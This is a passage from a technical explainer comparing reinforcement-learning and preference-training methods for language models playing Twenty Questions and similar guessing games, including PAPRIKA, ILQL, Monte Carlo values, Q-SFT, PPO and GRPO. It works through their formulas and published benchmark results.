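where h_w is the better game, h_l the worse one, β a constant and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula has the same shape as ordinary DPO, but the sums run over every turn of a game instead of over one reply.

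The gradient of this objective raises the log-probability of every question in the better game and lowers that of every question in the worse one by the same weight. Pairing makes this more precise than filtering, because whatever the two games share at the start cancels out. Suppose the better game is a perfect one (halve, halve, right name) and the worse one is the −4 game with the repeated question. If both open with the same words, the opening question contributes equally to both sums and has no net effect. Where the games first differ, training favours halving over repeating, as it should. But it also makes the worse game's later halving question less probable, although nothing was wrong with that question. In real games, the cancellation depends on how long the wording stays the same, which is probably not long at a high temperature.

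Pairing games by target removes the advantage of getting an easy object, but choosing the fastest of 20 games still favours lucky guesses. In the eight-object game, a guesser that opened every game by naming a random object would have about a 93 per cent chance of winning at least one of 20 games on its first guess. Such lucky guesses are rarer in PAPRIKA because it has many more targets, and requiring paired games to differ substantially in length excludes pairs that a single lucky guess at the end would decide.

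The DPO objective also depends only on how probable the better game is relative to the worse one, so training can make both less probable as long as the worse one falls further. To counter this, the researchers add the imitation objective to the DPO objective with equal weight, a combination known as RPO. They also use only one pair per target, because using several made the problem worse.

### What PAPRIKA gained

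Averaged over the ten groups, the success rate rose by 47 per cent of its original value after training on about 22,500 examples, counting each pair as one. The paper plots each group's results and reports improvements in all ten. In Twenty Questions and Guess My City, the trained model also needed fewer turns on average. Imitation followed by the preference stage worked better than imitation alone in all four groups where the researchers compared them, so the bad games added to what the model learned from the good ones.

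Some of the average gain may come from learning the reply format rather than better strategy, because a reply in the wrong format counts as a failure in the program-run groups. The two guessing games have no such rule, so their improvement is easier to interpret.

As a control, the researchers tested whether just any multi-turn data would have helped by fine-tuning the same starting model on 100,000 conversations between people and GPT-4. It did worse on all the tasks. They suspect that ordinary conversations reward coherence more than information gathering. This fits the objection to plain cloning, since a clone can learn to seek information only from data that contain examples of it.

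The main test of general skill leaves one group out of training and tests the model on it. After training on the other nine groups, success in the bandit task rose from 42.25 to 62.25 per cent. The other results that the paper plots also improved, though Mastermind hardly did. Skills have to transfer further to the bandit task than to Twenty Questions. A model trained without Twenty Questions has still practised asking questions in Guess My City and customer service, while the bandit task shares much less with the other groups. However, on a standard version of the bandit problem that scores every choice, PAPRIKA's advantage over the starting model disappeared as the number of buttons grew.

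### Choosing which targets to practise on

Playing the games cost far more than updating the model, so the researchers also tested a curriculum that selects promising targets. A target is useless for pairing if all 20 games about it go equally well or equally badly. They measure its potential by the coefficient of variation,

ν = standard deviation / mean

of the results of its games. Computing ν for every target would require playing all the games first, so the curriculum estimates it for groups of similar targets. It favours groups with a high average ν so far and adds a bonus for groups it has seldom tried.

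GPT-4o-mini sorted the Twenty Questions targets into easy, medium and hard. The model then trained for three rounds, each with 250 targets and 20 new games per target. The curriculum beat random selection by 1.4 per cent in average success, and by 3.3 per cent in the share of targets that the model found in at least one of four attempts.

These gains are small, and one reason may be that the researchers measured results by the number of turns, counting a failure as 20. A standard deviation of 3 turns gives a ν of 0.5 when the mean is 6 turns, but only 0.2 when the mean is 15. ν therefore favours easy targets over hard ones whose games vary just as much in length.

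### Between imitation and reinforcement learning

PAPRIKA's first stage trains the model to imitate a filtered set of games. Its second stage uses DPO to train on preferences between whole games, so it is multi-turn training, but it has no critic and does not estimate the value of any question. In the main experiment, all the games come from the model before fine-tuning. The curriculum experiment is closer to online reinforcement learning, because each round uses new games from the latest version of the model. The researchers chose DPO because it needs less computing power than online reinforcement learning, which they expect to work better on the same tasks.

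The main experiment depended on how well the starting model could already play. In Twenty Questions, the untrained model never found 240 of the 1,499 training targets, even though it played 20 games for each. Those targets supplied no successful game to imitate and no pair to compare, so the model learned nothing from about 4,800 failed games, even if some of the questions in them were good.

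## Offline learning of a value for every token

Unlike PAPRIKA, a method that learns values can use games about targets the guesser never found, because it only has to predict how many points the guesser goes on to lose. LMRL-Gym includes two such offline methods, Monte Carlo value learning and Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL). Both learn a Q-value for every token and use it to adjust the probability that a cloned guesser writes that token.

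### Monte Carlo values

For each token that the guesser wrote in a recorded game, the training program computes Gₜ, the discounted return from that token to the end. It then trains a language model to predict it:

minimise E[ (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Gₜ)² ]

Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average outcome, so if many recorded guessers ask the same question in similar positions, its Q-value settles at their average return over the rest of the game. A question that often comes before a failure gets a low value, even though no single failed game shows which question caused the failure.

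To play, the guesser combines these values with the token probabilities π_β of a model cloned from the recorded games:

π(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) exp( β Q(s, a) )

The sign ∝ means that the guesser rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and β sets how much the values count. Abdulhai and colleagues use a β of 16 in both guessing games. Suppose the guesser has written "Is it a" and the clone gives "tool" and "fruit" the same probability of coming next. If the Q-value of "tool" is 0.1 points higher, "tool" becomes about five times as likely as "fruit", and if it is 0.5 points higher, about 3,000 times as likely.

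The formula in their paper differs slightly and includes the Q-value in an exponent on the cloned probability. Q-values in these games are never positive, so that version would favour the tokens to which the clone gives the lowest probability. The difference is presumably a misprint, since the paper cites the ILQL paper for the procedure, and the formula there has the exponential form.

A small study found no sign that adjusting every token this strongly produces strange language. Sixteen participants rated the naturalness of conversations from the two guessing games and Car Dealer. They gave at least a middling mark to 59 per cent of the Monte Carlo model's conversations and 56 per cent of GPT's, a difference that was not statistically significant.

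### How ILQL improves on recorded play

A more basic limitation of Monte Carlo values is that they depend on what the recorded guessers did next, including their mistakes. Suppose some recorded guessers play the eight-object game by naming one object after another, which averages −3.5. Others open with a question that halves the set, but whenever four objects are left, they repeat an old question with probability two thirds and halve the set otherwise. These repeats waste two turns on average, so the opening question gets a Monte Carlo value of −4.5, compared with −2.5 under best play.

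A guesser that follows these values opens by naming an object instead of asking a question that halves the set. It avoids halving because of the mistake of repeating questions when four objects are left, even though the same values would stop it from making that mistake.

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, call this single-step improvement and designed ILQL to take many steps. Besides the cloned guesser, ILQL trains a value model with separate output layers (heads) for Q and V. It also keeps a slowly changing copy of the value model, so the numbers it learns from do not jump with every update. The value model has two Q heads, and ILQL uses the lower of their predictions.

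The Q heads learn from a bootstrapped target instead of the final result:

minimise E[ (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))² ]

Here s′ is the conversation after token a. It adds only that token to the conversation, unless a is the last token of a question, when it also includes the oracle's answer.

The V head learns from the Q-values of the recorded tokens, using an expectile loss. If u = Q(s, a) − V(s), the loss is

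τu² when u is positive or zero, and (1 − τ)u² when u is negative.

At τ = 0.5, the loss weights overestimates and underestimates equally, so V becomes the average Q-value of the recorded tokens. At τ = 0.7, it weights underestimates more than twice as heavily as overestimates, so V moves towards the Q-values of the better tokens. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded token. This avoids searching the whole vocabulary for a maximum, which could select a token that no recorded guesser wrote and whose estimated value is unreliable.

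In the eight-object example, treating each question as one action and leaving out the discount, the expectile has the following effect:

| τ | Value with four objects left | Value of opening by halving | Value of opening by naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3.50 | −4.50 | −3.50 |
| 0.7 | −2.36 | −3.36 | −3.50 |
| 0.99 | −1.52 | −2.52 | −3.50 |

With τ at 0.5, the result is the same as with Monte Carlo. At 0.7, halving becomes the better opening, but only by 0.14 points. With a β of 4, which Abdulhai and colleagues use for ILQL in the guessing games, this lead multiplies the odds of halving by less than two. At 0.99, halving leads by almost a full point, which multiplies its odds by about fifty. However, a high τ also inflates V when any token's Q-value is too high by mistake.

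ILQL uses separate Q and V heads to distinguish skill from luck. The Q heads average over the oracle's possible answers, and the expectile favours only better token choices. If ILQL applied the expectile directly to game results, it would treat lucky guesses as good play, as filtered cloning does.

### The conservative penalty and the choice of tokens

ILQL adjusts the cloned guesser in almost the same way as Monte Carlo learning:

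π(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) exp( β (Q(s, a) − V(s)) )

*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) still uses Monte Carlo and ILQL as its two offline methods. It distinguishes them partly by how they weight tokens: Monte Carlo uses Q, and ILQL uses the advantage, which is Q minus V(s). This makes no difference in practice, because V(s) is the same for every token in a given position and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The two methods therefore differ only in how they learn Q.

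The clone gives a small probability to almost every token, including those that never occur in similar recorded positions. Training has not corrected the Q-values of such tokens, and one that is far too high could make the guesser write nonsense. ILQL therefore adds a conservative penalty:

−α log [ exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b) ]

where a is the recorded token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, with Q-values in place of the model's usual scores. It raises the value of the recorded token relative to all others. Snell and colleagues found that a small α was enough because the clone's probabilities already rule out most bad tokens.

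They also tried training a new guesser on the recorded tokens, giving more weight to tokens with high advantage. This scored slightly worse than adjusting the clone and was much more sensitive to its settings. *VLM Q-Learning* (2025) has since made a simpler form of this idea work for models that handle images as well as text. It leaves out actions it predicts will reduce later performance and fine-tunes the model on the rest. This is filtered cloning applied to single actions, so it can keep the good questions from a bad game. *Best-of-Q* (2026) uses the underlying method, implicit Q-learning, to rank whole actions that such a model proposes.

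### Joining parts of different games

Snell and colleagues illustrate the advantage of bootstrapping with film reviews. In their hypothetical data, most positive sentences begin "The movie was" and most negative ones begin "The movie wasn't", but the best sentences also begin "The movie wasn't". A single-step method averages over everything that follows "wasn't", so it chooses "was". Bootstrapping with a high enough expectile gives "wasn't" the value of its best continuations.

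The Wordle experiment sets the same trap, using recorded games by three simulated players. One plays well, another copies the first player's first two guesses and then plays badly, and the third is mediocre throughout. The shared opening looks poor on average because half of its continuations are bad. ILQL can join the opening of a bad player's game to the strong player's continuation, so the bad ending no longer counts against the opening. As expected, ILQL's learned values favoured the moves towards the misleading position, while the single-step method's values favoured the safer moves. ILQL also did better on real Wordle games collected from Twitter.

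Such joins are harder in the guessing games, because two conversations match word for word far less often than two Wordle positions do.

### Asking questions about a hidden picture

Snell and colleagues also tested ILQL on Visual Dialogue, a question-asking task close to Guess My City. The trained model asks questions about a picture given only to the answerer, and a separate program tries to identify the picture from the conversation. The model loses one point for every turn until the program can identify the picture.

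The recorded conversations were already nearly optimal for this reward, so the researchers added two harder versions. In one, the asker loses two more points whenever the answerer says yes or no. In the stricter one, it also loses two points for other brief answers, such as "I can't tell". The asker therefore has to learn which questions lead the answerer to give fuller answers.

| Method | Standard reward | Yes/no penalty | Stricter penalty |
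|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Filtered cloning | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Single-step values | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

The margins of error range from 0.13 to 0.35, so the four methods are indistinguishable on the standard reward. ILQL has the best average with both penalties, but most of its improvement over cloning comes from learning any values at all. Single-step values achieve more than 90 per cent of ILQL's gain with the yes/no penalty and almost 90 per cent with the stricter one. ILQL is clearly better than single-step values only with the stricter penalty.

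Avoiding yes-or-no questions barely affected how well the model found the picture. The ILQL model trained with a penalty for yes/no questions scored −5.41 on the standard reward, compared with −5.21 for the model trained on that reward. The model trained with the penalty had learned to ask different kinds of questions that were about as informative.

### Results on the two guessing games

Abdulhai and colleagues compared both value methods with cloning, online training and GPT-4, which was prompted with example games but not trained on the task. The figures below come from the 2023 version of their paper. The table also gives normalised scores, calculated with the paper's formula from its published minimum, average and maximum returns.

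| Method | Twenty Questions: return | Published score | Recalculated score | Guess My City: return | Published score | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | −16.0 | 57.1 | 64 | −17.0 | 30.0 | 59 |
| Filtered cloning | −14.6 | 77.1 | 79 | −15.2 | 48.0 | 68 |
| Monte Carlo | −13.9 | 87.1 | 86 | −11.2 | 88.0 | 87 |
| ILQL | −14.2 | 82.9 | 83 | −12.5 | 75.0 | 81 |
| PPO (online) | −14.9 | 72.9 | 76 | −15.1 | 49.9 | 68 |
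| Online filtered cloning | −16.8 | 55.2 | 55 | −19.2 | 31.6 | 33 |
| Prompted GPT-4 | −13.0 | 95.7 | 96 | −10.13 | 92.3 | 92 |

The published scores of online filtered cloning and GPT-4 fit the averages and maximums that the paper gives, but those of the first five methods fit different scales. In Twenty Questions, they fit a recorded average of −16.5 and a maximum of −13. In Guess My City, they fit an average of −15 and a maximum of −10, except that PPO would get 49.0 instead of the published 49.9. The researchers probably changed the scale at some point without recalculating the older scores.

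If so, the published scores of the first five methods can't be compared with those of the last two. Monte Carlo beats ILQL on either scale, but its lead in Guess My City shrinks from 13 points to about 6. In raw returns, it leads by 1.3 questions per game in Guess My City and by only 0.3 in Twenty Questions.

Learning values helped much more in Guess My City than in Twenty Questions. Monte Carlo used 4.0 fewer questions than filtered cloning in the first game, but only 0.7 fewer in the second. One plausible reason is that Guess My City allows open questions, which vary more than yes-or-no questions in how much they reveal. The Visual Dialogue results are consistent with this, since values helped most when the asker had to change the kind of question it asked.

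GPT-4 beat every trained model in both games, but it was far larger than GPT-2 medium. Abdulhai and colleagues add that they trained the simulators on conversations written by GPT-3.5, which probably made these games unusually familiar to GPT-4. GPT-4 did much worse at Wordle and chess.

### Why did Monte Carlo beat ILQL?

ILQL should be the stronger method in principle, and in the mazes it clearly was. Abdulhai and colleagues observe that Monte Carlo came out ahead where the language is richer, and suggest that bootstrapping may be more difficult to scale up there. This is a conjecture about the results, and they did not test it by changing the language of a task while keeping everything else the same. The full set of tasks gives it mixed support:

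| Task | Model | τ in ILQL | Monte Carlo score | ILQL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, position given | GPT-2 small | 0.99 | 75.0 | 99.9 |
| Maze, position hidden | GPT-2 small | 0.99 | 52.4 | 76.3 |
| House, position given | GPT-2 small | 0.7 | 71.9 | 91.8 |
| House, position hidden | GPT-2 small | 0.7 | 71.6 | 83.7 |
| Wordle | GPT-2 small | 0.7 | 94.9 | 97.7 |
| Full chess | GPT-2 small | 0.7 | 46.5 | 47.3 |
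| Chess endgames | GPT-2 small | 0.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 |
| Twenty Questions | GPT-2 medium | 0.7 | 87.1 | 82.9 |
| Guess My City | GPT-2 medium | 0.7 | 88.0 | 75.0 |
| Car Dealer | GPT-2 XL | 0.7 | 57.2 | 46.3 |

The house task most resembles a maze with richer descriptions, and ILQL's lead is smaller there, as the conjecture predicts. But ILQL also loses in chess endgames, where the text is just a code for positions and moves. All three conversational tasks also use a larger model than the text games, so the differences in the table could be due to complex language, model size or both.

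The recorded data provide another explanation. In the mazes, no recorded game leads from the start to the goal, because the researchers kept each game within one part of the maze. A learner has to join several games to find a route, and bootstrapping is designed to do this. In Twenty Questions and Guess My City, the recorded guessers find every target at least once from the normal start, so a single step of improvement may be enough to learn most of what can be learned from these games.

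The need for bootstrapping to combine parts of different games is less certain than it seemed in 2022. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, found that Monte Carlo methods can also recombine experience. Bootstrapping did slightly better, but network size mattered much more than the choice of method. A large enough network may generalise what it learned from one position to similar ones.

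The high variance that usually weakens Monte Carlo methods, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), is also a mild problem in these games. Most recorded games of Twenty Questions fail and score −20, so the returns have a standard deviation of only 2.56 points, compared with 24.5 in the mazes. Bootstrapping therefore has less variance to remove in Twenty Questions, but it still has to pass the game's result back through every token, and each step can introduce error.

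Later research does not settle the question in general. *Le Critique* (2026) trains value functions for language models on Monte Carlo targets only, and recommends against relying more on bootstrapping because it introduces bias. But its values serve as a baseline for a policy gradient, whereas in ILQL the values directly determine which token the guesser writes. In robotics, by contrast, *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that bootstrapped estimates of success tracked task progress much better than Monte Carlo estimates, although both ideally have the same average target.

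The settings could also have affected the comparison. Abdulhai and colleagues used a β of 16 for Monte Carlo and 4 for ILQL in the guessing games, so the same difference in Q-values changed the Monte Carlo guesser's choices much more. ILQL's τ of 0.7 also kept its values fairly close to those of the recorded play. The settings can't be the whole explanation, because ILQL beat Monte Carlo on the house task with the same τ and an even lower β.

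The gap of 0.3 in Twenty Questions may be due to chance. If the trained guessers' returns varied as much as the recorded ones, each guesser would have to play almost 600 test games for that gap to equal two standard errors. The paper gives the number of test games for chess and Wordle but not for the guessing games. In Guess My City, about 80 games each would be enough for the gap of 1.3, so Monte Carlo's lead there is more credible. That lead still comes from a comparison of single scores, with no measure of how much they would change if the researchers retrained the models.

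### Q-SFT: values stored as probabilities

*Q-SFT*, by Hong, Dragan and Levine, attributes ILQL's difficulties to a mismatch with pretraining. A pretrained model already has useful probabilities for the next token, but ILQL learns its Q-values in new heads that start from random weights. The targets for those heads also shift as the estimates change, which can make training unstable in large networks. Q-SFT instead stores the values in the model's own token probabilities, using a loss close to ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

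The program first clones the recorded guessers to obtain π_β. It then trains a second copy of the pretrained model, with token probabilities p. For each recorded token a, it computes a weight from the reward and the next position:

w = r + γ max_b [ p(b | s′) / π_β(b | s′) ]

The values of p in this formula come from a slowly changing copy of the model. With N tokens in the vocabulary, training then maximises

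E[ w log p(a | s) + (1 − w)/(N − 1) Σ_{b≠a} log p(b | s) ]

With w = 1 this is ordinary cloning. A lower weight moves some of the probability from the recorded token to all the others.

The weights only make sense if returns lie between 0 and 1, so Twenty Questions needs a different scale. For example, a win on question k could earn (21 − k)/20 at the end of the game, and a failure could earn 0. This scale ranks games in the same order as the original scoring.

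Suppose the clone gives two tokens probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and their values on this scale are 0.9 and 0.6. Training then brings p to about 0.3 and 0.4, the product of each token's probability and value. The remaining 0.3 is spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. The formula for w divides p by the clone's probability to recover 0.9 and 0.6. Hong and colleagues prove that, apart from tokens with negligible value, p lies between π_β Q* and Q*, where Q* is the Q-value under best play, so p can underestimate a token's value but not overestimate it.

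During play, the guesser chooses tokens in proportion to π_β exp(βp), without the division. In the example, this favours the second token, because 0.4 is more than 0.3, although the first token has the higher value. The rule keeps rare tokens unlikely and raises the probability of tokens the clone already rates as likely. Some of Q-SFT's improvement might therefore come from making the clone less random, and the published comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of the learned values.

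On Twenty Questions, Q-SFT averaged −13.1 over 100 games, compared with −14.2 for ILQL and −17.3 for cloning, all using GPT-2 medium. GPT-3.5, prompted to reason before each question, scored −13.2. Q-SFT beat ILQL by 1.1 questions per game, more than three times Monte Carlo's lead over ILQL in LMRL-Gym. But the Q-SFT experiments did not include Monte Carlo, the best offline method on this game in LMRL-Gym. Monte Carlo's LMRL-Gym score of −13.9 cannot safely be compared with the Q-SFT results, because cloning scored −16.0 in LMRL-Gym with the same type of model, 1.3 points better than in the Q-SFT experiments.

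The other LMRL-Gym results fit the idea that Q-SFT benefits from pretraining. For Wordle and chess, the researchers replaced the pretrained weights with random ones, because the text of these games is so unlike natural language. Q-SFT was then no better than ILQL at Wordle (−2.11 against −2.08) and only slightly better at chess (0.15 against 0.09).

The researchers also tested the idea directly by training on only a tenth of the recorded Twenty Questions games, so that the guesser had to rely more on what it already knew. With GPT-2 large and GPT-2 XL, about two and five times the size of GPT-2 medium, Q-SFT clearly outperformed ILQL. This may be because Q-SFT keeps more of the larger models' knowledge, as they believe, or because its loss is more stable in large networks. The two methods differ in both respects, so it is impossible to determine which one matters by changing only the model's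 size.

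## Online learning from the result of the whole game

Online training lets the guesser try questions that no recorded guesser asked. The usual starting point is PPO, the policy-gradient method that performed best on LMRL-Gym's chess endgames.

### PPO on a conversation

Training starts from a clone of the recorded guessers and runs for many rounds. In each round, the guesser plays a batch of games against the oracle. The training program then estimates an advantage for every token the guesser wrote and changes the probabilities of those tokens in a few small updates. Abdulhai and colleagues use 2,048 games per round in both guessing games.

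The conversation also contains the oracle's words, which the guesser did not choose. The log-probability of a whole game is

log P(game) = Σ log π_θ(guesser's tokens) + Σ log P(oracle's tokens)

and the weights θ appear only in the first sum. The program therefore masks the oracle's tokens, which means that the guesser reads them but they don't count in the loss. Without the mask, successful games would also train the guesser to write the oracle's answers.

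The advantages come from generalised advantage estimation, with λ at 0.95 and a discount of 0.99. The critic is one extra linear layer on the guesser's network. If each token is a step and a question has eight tokens, a residual ten questions later is multiplied by (0.99 × 0.95)⁸⁰, which is less than 1 per cent. The end of a long game therefore has almost no direct effect on the opening question's advantage. Credit reaches that question mainly through the critic's estimates of the positions that follow it. If those estimates don't distinguish promising positions from hopeless ones, the opening question gets almost no training.

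The program makes several updates from the same batch, so the guesser gradually moves away from the version that played the games. PPO limits this by comparing each token's new probability with its old one:

ρ = π_θ(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

and maximising

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where A is the advantage and the clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage earns nothing more once its probability has risen by a fifth, and one with a negative advantage earns nothing more once its probability has fallen by a fifth. These limits apply per token. If all eight tokens of a question rise by a fifth, the question becomes more than four times as likely in a single round.

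The last component is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It subtracts

0.01 × log [ π_θ(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ]

from the reward for each token, where π_ref is a fixed copy of that model. On average this penalises the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and 0.01 is the KL coefficient. The penalty is mild in the guessing games. Doubling the probability of all eight tokens in a question costs about 0.06 points, compared with the full point that a wasted question loses.

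### What PPO gained in LMRL-Gym

In both guessing games, PPO improved on the clone it started from by only one or two questions per game. It performed about as well as filtered cloning and worse than Monte Carlo values, so learning from new games did not guarantee better play. PPO also had no more games to learn from than the offline methods, because Abdulhai and colleagues limited it to fewer than 100,000 samples. If a sample is a game, that limit allows 48 rounds.

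PPO was also unstable in some tasks. The model would improve for a while, and then its performance would collapse. Abdulhai and colleagues saw this mainly in the maze and write that they don't know the cause. They tried adjusting the KL coefficient and adding an imitation loss to keep the model close to the recorded play. Their final settings use a KL coefficient of 0.1 for the mazes, ten times the value for the guessing games, and an imitation loss only for Wordle. The paper doesn't report a collapse in either guessing game, so instability doesn't obviously explain PPO's modest results there. Zhou and colleagues also use PPO as a baseline for ArCHer.

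### The Entity-Deduction Arena

In *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games*, Zhang, Lu and Jaitly (2023) trained larger models with PPO on the Entity-Deduction Arena, a different version of Twenty Questions. The arena has a set of 500 things and a set of 500 celebrities. Each set is split into 300 targets for training, 100 for development and 100 for testing, so a guesser cannot do well on the test targets by memorising the training targets.

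GPT-3.5 plays the oracle. It can answer yes or no, with a third option of "maybe" for things and "dunno" for celebrities. It receives only the target and the latest question, because the full conversation made its answers less accurate. Volunteers checked 300 answers for each of the lists of things and celebrities and found about 3 per cent of them wrong. If errors are independent, about 43 per cent of eighteen-question games contain at least one wrong answer.

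The guesser wins as soon as its question contains the target's name. A win scores

1 − 0.02 × max(turns − 5, 0)

and a failure scores 0. A win on the twentieth question is therefore worth 0.70, compared with 1 for a win within five. LMRL-Gym's return hardly distinguishes a late win from a failure, whereas this score mainly measures whether the guesser finds the target at all.

The researchers first collected games that GPT-3.5 played on all 600 training targets and fine-tuned Vicuna, an open chat model, to imitate them. One version learned from all the games and another only from the wins. They then trained the second version with PPO, using things but no celebrities as targets.

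| Guesser | Things: success | Things: score | Celebrities: success | Celebrities: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 9% | 0.07 | 6% | 0.05 |
| imitating all games | 13% | 0.10 | 16% | 0.13 |
| imitating wins | 23% | 0.20 | 15% | 0.13 |
| imitating wins, then PPO | 26% | 0.22 | 16% | 0.14 |
| Vicuna 13B | 18% | 0.15 | 22% | 0.18 |
| imitating all games | 21% | 0.17 | 22% | 0.18 |
| imitating wins | 25% | 0.21 | 23% | 0.19 |
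| imitating wins, then PPO | 27% | 0.23 | 26% | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 0.23 | 27% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 0.26 | 50% | 0.40 |

Most of the improvement on things came from imitating winning games. The 7B model gained 14 percentage points from imitation and 3 from PPO, and the 13B model gained 7 and 2. The PPO gains are not much larger than the variation between repeated tests, which was 1 or 2 points for most of these models.

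The 7B model's gain looks more doubtful on the 30 test targets per list that the researchers also gave to human players. Its success rate on things fell from 28 per cent after imitation to 15 per cent after PPO, and its rate on celebrities fell from 21 to 9 per cent. The 13B model improved from 29 to 31 per cent on things and from 22 to 35 per cent on celebrities. Human players found 24 per cent of the things and 31 per cent of the celebrities. PPO therefore seems to have helped the larger model a little, while its effect on the smaller one depends on which targets are in the test.

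PPO mostly made the guesser more reliable on targets that the original Vicuna sometimes found. It did little for targets that Vicuna never found, where imitation worked better. PAPRIKA has the same limit, since a guesser that learns from its own games needs to win occasionally. Zhang and colleagues had therefore limited PPO training to the 209 targets that at least one off-the-shelf model had found, with 32 games for each.

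They also gave the guesser a bonus for early "yes" answers:

max(0.2 − 0.025 × turn, 0)

Counting turns from one, seven "yes" answers in a row earn 0.70 in bonuses, as much as a win on the twentieth question. With a larger starting bonus, such as 0.5, the model more often asked trivial questions for which a "yes" is worthless, including whether the target was an entity. With the smaller bonus, the models trained by reinforcement learning received no more "yes" answers than the models trained only by imitation.

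In another experiment, the score depended on both good questions and a final player who could use the answers. The score on things fell from 0.26 to 0.10 when Vicuna 7B played the last turn of GPT-4's games, and rose only from 0.07 to 0.08 when GPT-4 played the last turn of Vicuna's games.

### One score for the whole game

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) avoids training a critic. The guesser plays a group of G games about the same target, and the program compares their returns:

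Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

Every token the guesser wrote in game i gets the score Aᵢ. As in PAPRIKA, games compete only with others about the same target.

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to multi-turn tasks with StarPO, a framework that optimises the total reward of a whole conversation. StarPO can use PPO with a critic or GRPO without one. In the main experiments, each batch has eight starting points with 16 attempts at each. None of the four tasks is a guessing game, but later work that rewards changes in a guesser's beliefs uses StarPO as a baseline.

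This way of sharing credit is still common. *SLIC* (2026), which trains small models to adjust analogue circuits, and *OpenWebRL* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, both describe giving every turn the same group-relative score.

The eight-object game shows what such a score can and cannot distinguish. Suppose a guesser always opens with a halving question. With four objects left, it either halves them or repeats the old question, with equal probability, and never repeats twice. Once two are left, it names one at random. Four kinds of game are then equally likely, and a group with one of each gets these scores:

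| Game | Return | Score of every question |
|---|---|---|
| halve, halve, right name | −2 | +1.41 |
| halve, halve, wrong name, right name | −3 | 0 |
| halve, repeat, halve, right name | −3 | 0 |
| halve, repeat, halve, wrong name, right name | −4 | −1.41 |

The last game is the recorded game from earlier. Its repeated question gets −1.41, but so do both halving questions and the winning guess. In the third game, the repeated question gets 0 because a lucky guess made up for it.

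### Why averaging still works

The guesser can still learn not to repeat itself. The repeated question scores 0 in one game and −1.41 in another, so it averages −0.71. Halving at the same point averages +0.71. The opening question occurs in all four games and averages 0. Training therefore moves probability from repeating to halving and does not change the probability of the opening question.

However, naming the right object also averages +0.71 and naming the wrong one −0.71, so luck and skill get equal credit in this group, and the guesser learns to name this particular target first. In a group where the target is the other remaining object, the scores of the two names are reversed, so they cancel over many targets. But the repeated question averages −0.71 whatever the target is. A batch therefore needs many different targets as well as many games about each.

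It also needs more games when the games are longer. Suppose we want to know whether a question costs one point more than the alternative, and the other turns add independent luck, each with a standard deviation of σ. With T such turns, the variance of the return is Tσ². For the one-point difference to equal two standard errors, the guesser has to play about

n = 8Tσ²

games with each question. If σ is 0.5, that means 2 games with one lucky turn, 10 with five and 40 with twenty. This is for a single question in a single position, and real conversations rarely reach the same position twice, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* describes scores for whole conversations as simple and robust, but slow to pass credit back to early steps that matter.

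As with PAPRIKA's pairs, a group whose games all have the same return teaches nothing, because every score is zero. *OpenWebRL* discards such groups.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also exaggerate a single narrow win. Under LMRL-Gym's scoring, if a group of 16 games has only one win, on the twentieth question, that game returns −19 and the other 15 return −20. Dividing by the small standard deviation gives every question in the winning game a score of +3.87. The guesser then learns strongly from a game that was only one point better, perhaps because of a lucky final guess.

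### Changing how the score is shared

Small differences in the formula also change which questions gain credit. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies a variant that counts each game's reward once per turn before taking the mean. In guessing games, bad games are long, so they count more times and lower the mean. In the four-game example, the mean falls from −3 to −3.125, and the third game's score, including that of its wasted question, rises from 0 to +0.18.

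Wang and colleagues' objective divides each game's contribution by its number of tokens, so if all questions are the same length, a question in a twenty-question game counts a quarter as much as one in a five-question game. *OpenWebRL* does not similarly divide by the number of turns, because doing so would weaken learning from hard tasks that need many steps.

*MTDrive* (2026), a method for autonomous driving, addresses the shared score by giving each turn its own reward and comparing it with the rewards for the same turn in other attempts. This prevents a good second turn from making up for a poor first one in the score, but only if the rewards distinguish good turns from bad ones. In the eight-object example, every game loses one point on each of the first two turns, so halving and repeating would both score zero, and the method would give credit only for naming the object.

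Training can also be unstable. Wang and colleagues found that both PPO and GRPO often improved early and then collapsed into what they call the "Echo Trap", in which the model's varied reasoning turns into repeated phrases. Less variation in reward was often an early sign of collapse, and the model usually didn't recover after a sudden spike in the size of the updates. PPO lasted longer in two of the tasks, but GRPO was more stable in Frozen Lake, a navigation game with random slips, probably because the randomness made values hard for PPO's critic to learn.

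StarPO-S is meant to prevent training from collapsing. It trains on the starting points where results vary most, and also changes the critic and the clipping. In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the most variable 75 per cent of starting points delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping only the top 50 per cent prevented it. PAPRIKA's curriculum selects targets similarly.

### GEM's comparison

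*GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) introduces a collection of training environments that includes text games, mathematics and question answering with a search tool. It compares PPO, GRPO and simpler policy gradients on eight environments, using the same code and starting from Qwen3 base models. Its PPO treats each reply as one action, unlike LMRL-Gym's version, which treats each token as an action.

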